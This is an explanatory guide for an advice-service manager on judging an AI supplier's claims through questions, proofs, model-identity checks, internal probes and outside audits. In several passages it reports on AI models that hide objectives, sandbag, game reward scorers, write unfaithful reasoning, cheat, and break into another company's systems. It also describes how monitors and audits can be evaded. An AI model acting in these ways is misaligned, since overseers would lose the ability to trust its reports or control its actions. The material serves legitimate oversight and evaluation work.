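The supplier didn't train the model and may not know how the developer trained it, but it should know everything about the parts it added. The manager can reasonably expect full answers to most of the questions below, and a link or "we don't know" for the two about training data and test questions.

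| Question | What a useful reply contains | What an empty reply sounds like |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers our questions, and when will it change? | The exact version, any substitute models, and a promise of notice before a change | "We always use the latest AI" |
| What does your system prompt tell it to do? | The text, or at least every rule on sources, length and topics to avoid | "It's optimised for advice work" |
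| Which filters can block or alter an answer? | The topics, what the user sees, and the share of harmless questions blocked | "We have industry-leading safeguards" |
| What has the model been trained to refuse? | A link to the developer's rules, and the supplier's own tests on benefits questions | "It only refuses harmful requests" |
| How recent is its information? | The last date of data collection, when it searches, and which sites it uses | "It's connected to the internet" |
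| How did the developer select the training data? | Each step, its purpose and how it works | "High-quality, curated data" |
| Had the model seen the questions in the tests you quote? | The share that overlapped, how the developer looked for them, and the score without them | "The tests are independent" |
| Who keeps what our staff type, and does anyone train on it? | Each company that receives it, for how long, and how to opt out | "We take privacy seriously" |

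She can check several of these replies herself. If the supplier says that its filters block fewer than 1 in 200 harmless questions, she would expect about two blocks at most in her 400. Nine or more would be very hard to explain by bad luck. If the supplier says that the assistant searches the official site for every question about rates, she can test this by asking for a rate that changed last week. She can also ask the supplier which of the four kinds of filtering produced the vague answer about fraud investigators. A supplier that knows its product should be able to find out within a day or two, and if its own prompt is the cause, it can change the prompt.

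If a company lacks some piece of information, the index team generally still awards the point when the company admits this and names whoever has it. The manager could mark her supplier the same way. "The developer hasn't published that, and here is what we asked them" is a better reply than a paragraph about commitment to transparency, and it tells her whom to ask next. The replies about version changes and clients' data should also go into the contract, since a salesperson's email won't help her much if the model changes later.

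## Evidence other than sampled answers: proofs, identity checks and the model's internals

The manager's 400 graded answers can't show whether the supplier keeps any promise in the contract to give notice before changing the model, or what went on inside the model. Other kinds of evidence can help with both. A machine-checked proof can settle a single claim without sampling, an identity check compares the model now in use with the one she tested, and researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for falsehoods and hidden aims.

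### Answers that come with a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The reader therefore has to trust the kernel and understand the statement it checked, but doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or even follow the argument.

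Checking a proof by computer saves the most work when the statement is short and the proof is long. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians expected to need several years to put Andrew Wiles's proof into a form that a computer can check. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal Anthropic model did it in 11 days, proving at least 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read those theorems to be confident in the result, because the statement fits on one line. Anthropic also published both an ordinary paper and a formalisation of a mathematical result that Claude found in 2026. A careful reader would still have the checker list the assumptions behind a proof, since an author can leave a gap or add a convenient assumption.

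Understanding the statement can be harder than it sounds. Suppose the supplier has an AI system write a benefits calculator and prove it correct. For each client *c*, due(*c*) is the amount the rules give and paid(*c*) is the amount the calculator pays, both in whole cents. The theorem is

paid(*c*) − due(*c*) = 0 for every client *c*

and Lean accepts the proof. The manager would take this to mean that every client gets exactly the right amount. But Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero instead. A client who is due 5,000 cents and gets 3,400 passes, because 3,400 − 5,000 = 0. The theorem really says that the calculator never overpays anyone, and a calculator that pays every client nothing satisfies it. The supplier should have proved that paid(*c*) = due(*c*).

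Even the corrected theorem depends on the definition of due(*c*). If that definition contains last year's savings limit, a calculator proved to match it will pay the wrong amounts. Somebody who knows the benefit rules still has to check the definitions, although that is much less work than checking the whole program.

### Proofs about a whole network

Engineers can also prove some facts about a neural network itself. They usually prove that the output stays within a stated range for every input within a stated range, including inputs that no test has tried. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict.

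Each of those networks had only 300 artificial neurons that are either on or off, which already allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Newer tools can analyze image classifiers with millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), typically to prove that a tiny change to a picture won't change its label. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about a commercial one.

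Proving that a model "tells the truth" is difficult partly because of the model's size. Someone would also first have to define, in mathematics, what every possible sentence means and whether it is true. Anyone who had those definitions could look up the answers without the model.

The manager can get a narrower guarantee more easily. The assistant can be required to put any savings limit it quotes in a fixed place in its reply, so that a short program can compare the figure with this year's official table and block the reply if they differ. Engineers could prove that program correct, and the guarantee would hold whatever the model wrote.

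*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems that act in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a dose changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would keep the level within a safe range. The certificate could also be weaker, for example a limit on the probability of harm.

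In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs are about symbols, and apply to the real world only as far as the world model is right. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and even a perfect model would need measurements that nobody can take. The outdated savings limit is the same problem on a much smaller scale. Supporters can reply that a world model may be deliberately cautious, and that experts can inspect it more easily than they can inspect a neural network. The proposal looks most promising for narrow systems in surroundings that engineers already understand. It would do little for benefits advice, where the harm depends on what a worried client does after reading a letter.

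### Is it the model she tested?

Some services sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. Of the 24 resold versions, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed check supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it or show intent.

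The manager's supplier is presumably more respectable than that. But even such a company might send some questions to a smaller model when demand is high, or save money by switching to a *quantised* version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

Asking an assistant which model it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) usually got other companies' models to identify themselves as Meta's Llama by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

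#### Comparing the outputs

A better method is to compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, and measure how similar the replies are. Their measure counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token. The test statistic is

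(average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity across the two sets)

The statistic should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. If the averages are 20, 22 and 18 matching positions, the statistic is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give 6 or more, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

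In simulations, the test detected altered models, such as quantised ones, with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and 11 gave different answers from the published model. Some of the differences were as large as if the provider had used another model altogether, though a faulty setting could also be the cause. (One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. He did the work at Stanford, and the company didn't see the results before publication.)

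A dishonest provider can avoid detection by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the replies came from a quantised model, the test flagged the service hardly more often than an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so an auditor should use new prompts that look like ordinary ones.

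Honest providers also make identity checks harder, because they choose different settings and add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a check that allows for these differences. The auditor runs the claimed model privately and calculates how surprising each of the service's replies would be if that model had written it. A setting such as a higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising, so the auditor corrects for the average. If a cheaper model wrote one reply in ten, a few replies will still be very surprising after this correction, and the auditor counts those.

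When a substitute model gave 10% of the replies, this method detected it from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. On 26 honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao's, detected none of the substitutions they were tried on at that 10% rate. An audit cost under 16 cents in fees plus a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). But in one comparison, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the new method never detected it at the 10% rate and rarely did at 25%.

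The method also requires a copy of the model, which outsiders can't get for Claude, GPT or Gemini. An auditor can use Gao's test without a copy, by comparing the supplier's answers with those from the developer's own service or with those the supplier gave last month. The manager would learn little from a difference between the supplier's answers and the developer's, because the supplier's instructions and search also change the answers. If the answers differed from last month's, she would at least know that something had changed.

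A provider could make these checks easier by sharing the random seed behind each reply. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the general pattern of answers from checks that use the seed to recompute a particular reply. Even with the seed, an exact match is unlikely. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, with the randomness switched off, and never got identical output, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

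#### Secure hardware

Stronger checks need the provider's help. Zhou, Luo and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services in *From Models to Services* (2026) and found that customers acting alone cannot adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a provider.

The cheaper of these protections is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. When this area starts, the hardware signs a record of the software loaded into it, a step called *attestation*. A customer can compare this record with the one for the version that auditors tested, if somebody has published it. The customer's connection must also end inside the protected area, because otherwise the provider could send the signed record from one machine and the answers from another.

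In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, written for their company, Confidential.ai, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that running models this way reduced the number of tokens processed per second by only 1–3% with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with standard software. They didn't test whether the protection holds against attack. Confidential computing also moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker, and a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), notes that the trend has been to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. This matters because the provider, or a data centre working for it, has physical control of the machine.

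#### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular reply. It first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one model without revealing the model. It then attaches a proof to each reply, which a customer's computer checks against the fingerprint.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve that does this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes an ordinary processor about 17 seconds to check. Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

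These proofs are slow to produce, but the time required has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove one reply from a 7-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for another system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

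The proof applies to a modified version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, handles at most 1,024 tokens and always picks the most likely token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated normally matched the modified version's choices throughout. A provider would therefore have to serve customers the modified version. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

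FlashProve has the same weakness as the benefits calculator. Its developers proved in Lean that the method is sound, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so a person has to compare them.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that handles longer texts and random sampling. The system generates proofs for whole replies from a model with 32 billion parameters, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. It uses a whole-number version of the model, which agrees with the original on the most likely token only 86.3% of the time. The proofs also leak information about the model, so the system suits only models that are already public.

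A customer wouldn't need a proof of every reply. Suppose the supplier secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of replies, and the manager picks 50 past replies at random and asks for proofs. The chance that all 50 came from the right model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At Solberg's price, the check would cost $3.20.

| Check | What a good result supports | Who must cooperate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
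| Comparing outputs | The answers look like the trusted model's | Nobody, but the tester needs trusted answers to compare | Under $1 per audit |
| Secure hardware | The machine loaded a particular model and program | Provider and chip maker | 1–3% of speed if well configured |
| Cryptographic proof | A fixed model produced this reply to this input | Provider | About 40 to 95 times the normal computing |

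None of these checks shows that an answer is right. If the model learned last year's savings limit, it will give the wrong figure, and a valid proof will confirm only that the figure came from that model. Identity checks are useful because they show whether earlier evidence was gathered on the same model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems keep changing. If the manager could confirm that the model hadn't changed since March, she would have to worry only about changes to the prompt, the search and the benefit rules.

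### Detectors inside the model

A model computes thousands of numbers before it picks each token. A *probe* is a small program that takes some of those numbers and estimates, for example, whether the statement the model is writing is false. Researchers train it on statements they have labelled true or false.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that read a model's internals to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. On Llama 3.3 70B, when given a random invented item and a random genuine one, their probe rated the invented item as more likely to be invented 90% of the time. A method that compares the meanings of repeated answers did so 71% of the time. So the internals can contain information about errors that users can't get by asking again.

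Other probes are designed to detect lies, in which a model states something false although its internals carry the correct answer. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested one on situations such as a model concealing insider trading. The probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive replies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, if only one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, more than nine in ten flagged replies will be false alarms.

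A lie detector would also miss most of the errors that the manager worries about, because a model that learned the old savings limit has no correct figure inside it to conflict with the one it gives. Probes can also fail on statements unlike those they were trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that earlier probes did badly on simple sentences with "not" added. The manager has only black-box access, so she can't build a hallucination detector herself, but a supplier that advertises one should be able to say how it performs on benefits questions.

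### Searching for a hidden objective

A model might also behave well in ordinary use while pursuing an aim that its developer didn't intend. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could discover such an aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

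This exercise, which people often cite, is some evidence that auditors need deep access to a model. But if access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the fourth team, which lacked that access. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped.

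Later exercises make the value of internals look less certain. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some to underperform deliberately in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Examining outputs alone failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Probes of the models' internals were more promising but raised false alarms. Training the models on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform.

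*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 14 kinds of planted behaviour spread across 56 models. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other models to write varied questions, and these tools need no access to the internals. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the results don't give a general detection rate for real models. In all three exercises the researchers knew what they had hidden, whereas a team that searches a commercial model and finds nothing can't know whether it missed something.

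### How far to believe the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

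These models are several generations old, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The hints were also simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, argues that written reasoning reveals much more when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. On that view, a model could easily leave out that it copied an adviser's guess of 10,000, but would have more trouble hiding a long calculation of a couple's payments.

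Some assistants show users only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out even more. Whatever an assistant shows is still worth reading, because an adviser may spot a wrong limit or a mistaken assumption about a client's partner. Even if she finds no mistake, she should check the figure on the official page.

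## How to judge an outside audit, certificate or government test

The manager can't look inside the model or question the people who trained it, but outsiders sometimes can. Suppose her supplier's brochure has a page headed "Independently verified" that lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outside safety evaluation of the model, and pre-release tests by a government institute. These claims may all be true, but it's quite possible that nobody involved ever asked the assistant a question about benefits.

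An *audit*, strictly speaking, is an outside party's examination of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Brochures use the word for much else, so she should ignore the label and ask:

1. What claim did the assessor check?
2. Which version did they check, and in which product?
3. What could they see?
4. Who chose them, and who paid them?
5. Who could block, edit or delay the report?
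6. When does the finding lapse?

METR answered most of these questions openly when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Its report (METR, 2026) covers the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could send prompts and read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

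The fifth answer is awkward because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. OpenAI could therefore have blocked publication, and the evaluation doesn't count as formal oversight. METR still reported an unusually high rate of cheating, which is reassuring, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI asked for anything to be removed. The finding also concerns a model from June 2026, so little of it still applies if the supplier has since moved to GPT-6.2.

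Outside testers' findings often appear only as a paragraph in the developer's own system card. In a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about a model once it was on sale, but that results from before release stayed under a nondisclosure agreement or needed approval. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards. A favourable finding in a system card may be accurate, but the developer chose to include it.

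### What each kind of assessment covers

An evaluation of a model measures how one version behaves on a set of tests. It is the most likely of the assessments in this section to produce an error rate. The most useful evaluations for the manager are still studies like the medical trial and the broadcasters' test. When a developer brings in outside evaluators, they usually test for dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as adding evidence about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations".

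Auditors check whether a company's claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might examine the main product while one large customer gets a version with weaker safeguards. Among other risks, they want audits to cover unreliable products that harm their users, so an audit of this kind could in principle check accuracy.

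ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate should mean that somebody compared the organisation's policies, responsibilities and records with it. A supplier could log every complaint, hold a review each quarter and still sell an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) place the standard among guidance meant mainly for organisations' internal use. Their own method examines both how people built a system and how well it works, because they consider either one incomplete on its own. They assume, plausibly, that good procedures lead to better systems, but they didn't try to prove it. The manager should also ask whose certificate it is, since the supplier, the model's developer and the company that runs the servers might each have one.

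A conformity assessment under the EU AI Act compares a product with the Act's legal requirements. A buyer should ask which legal category the supplier has put the product in, whether the supplier or an outside body did the assessment, and what accuracy figure, if any, the assessment relies on. Deadlines can differ by category and legislators can change them, so the buyer should check them in the current official text, not the supplier's brochure.

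Government tests before release have mostly concerned security and weapons. In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they examined its biological, cyber and software abilities. The model completed 36% of cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level, and the testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. In tests like these, a high score can be a warning, because a model that answers expert biology questions very well may be more useful to someone making a weapon. An advice service also can't use the score to judge whether the model gets savings limits right.

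The US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also tested finished products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both governments, under which CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence about those two flaws, but printing "Tested by the government" next to a claim about accuracy would still be misleading.

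| Kind of assessment | What the assessor examines | What it says about the accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model | One version's behaviour on chosen tests | A lot if the questions resemble the user's, little if they concern dangerous abilities |
| Audit of a company | Whether its claims are true and it keeps its own rules | Usually little, though it can confirm that the company ran its published tests as described |
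| Management-system certificate | Policies, responsibilities and records | Nothing directly |
| EU conformity assessment | A product against legal requirements | Something, if the supplier shares the measurements |
| Government test before release | Mostly security, weapons-related abilities and safeguards | Almost nothing about everyday questions |

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same claim can deserve very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The readiness column gives their estimates from January 2026.

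| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts and outputs for several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some red teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the internals; samples of training data and logs; safety documents; records of incidents and decisions | Rerunning some of the company's own tests, checking that the tested model is the one in use, comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
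| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, all training data, any relevant member of staff, internal messages about safety | Constant monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, for several separately chosen teams, with inspections at short notice | Checks on the hardware, tamper-evident records, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the checks themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

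The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if its proposals are adopted.

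The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. An auditor could find, at AAL-3, that a company's safeguards are terrible. A supplier that advertises only "AAL-2" has therefore left out the important part, which is what the auditor found.

#### Mistakes and deception

The two lower levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to find deliberate deception. Suppose a developer promises to run a safety test before every release and gives the auditor a list of 200 releases, but careless staff skipped the test for 20 of them. An auditor who picks 20 releases at random and asks for the test records has about an 89% chance of finding at least one skipped test.

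Suppose the developer deliberately skipped the test once and left that release off the list. The auditor could examine all 200 records and find nothing wrong. Forged records could also pass this check. Random sampling works for mistakes because nobody has arranged to keep them out of the sample, but a developer who is hiding something can choose what goes on the list.

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they gather most of their evidence directly, but they still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. To rely less on those assumptions, auditors need evidence that the company can't easily manipulate. One source is *compute accounting*, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. If the chips did much more work in March than the listed projects explain, the company may have left out a training run.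 The auditors could then ask about it, and at AAL-3 they would have the authority to examine whatever they found.

An AAL-3 audit could still fail if the company had tampered with the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is meant to address that too, but Brundage and colleagues call it infeasible today and compare it with checking that countries keep an arms treaty. An advice service doesn't need that much confidence in its supplier, but governments worried about a developer with billions of dollars at stake might.

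### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked from their own offices for a few weeks around a release. Some now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that these evaluators can follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to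 have a board committee receive the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

#### Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company wants outsiders to see its confidential safety material and publish their conclusions.

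Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

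Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second.

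SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a supplier quotes "Anthropic's independent evaluators", the manager should find out which tier they were in, because a first-tier evaluator might have been unable to publish unfavorable findings.

#### OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine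 how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will measure errors in ordinary answers. Even if all of them went well, the manager would know no more than she does now about how well her assistant understands the savings limits for couples.

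Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is a good model of disclosure because it set out the terms before work began. Transluce's staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, unpaid, with access to a few models and some internal tests. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish both the requests and the refusals. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo will have a team of six for four months, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

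| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined material | Confidential material, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about removals | It can dispute them publicly | It can explain how they affect its conclusions | It can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
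| Another important limit | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Under the rule about conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that best shows whether people follow the written procedures.

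OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication so that it has time to fix what they find, according to the company's principles for assessors as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers, but less so for a finding that the company broke a promise. Readers should check whether the delay has a maximum length, because without one the company could block publication indefinitely.

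Transluce's pilot is as long as an AAL-1 audit and has some of the documents of an AAL-2 audit. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 and in some respects goes beyond it, but it falls short of AAL-3, which would require METR to have the authority to examine any system.

### When a review changed something

An audit deserves more trust if the auditor sometimes publishes unfavorable findings. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models posed limited risk from automating AI research. METR (2026) wrote in a May review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought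 the argument overlooked a way that AI could speed up research substantially.

METR had rejected the argument but had not shown that the conclusion was false. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes account of later changes to the report. It limits the finding to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and specifically excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The manager should look for a similar limit in any report a supplier sends her.

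Reviews can also change a document before the final version is published. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy, then a revised one on 3 March. It published reviews of both, described the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. In an earlier METR review, of a 2025 pilot report, both the report and the review changed over several rounds. METR judged the redactions in that report justified on balance. Such exchanges improve the final document, but they can also hide how weak the first draft was unless the reviewer keeps a record, as METR did.

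Outside reviewers have found faults in safeguards as well as in arguments. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. According to TMCnet, the UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded with changes that ranged from stricter enforcement to retraining. Both accounts of the repairs come from OpenAI. Often only the company confirms that it has fixed a fault an assessor found, so a claim that a fault has been fixed needs its own evidence.

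Sometimes the assessor gives no verdict. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A supplier could still truthfully say that Apollo had looked at the model.

### Objections to the current arrangements

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Six people who must read a company's internal documents and design their own tests will leave a lot unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

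They could both be right. A small team can find real faults, and each fault is real however much the team left unread. But its silence about everything else means very little. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

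The companies also choose their assessors. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Those two can speak only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to work more closely with them over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

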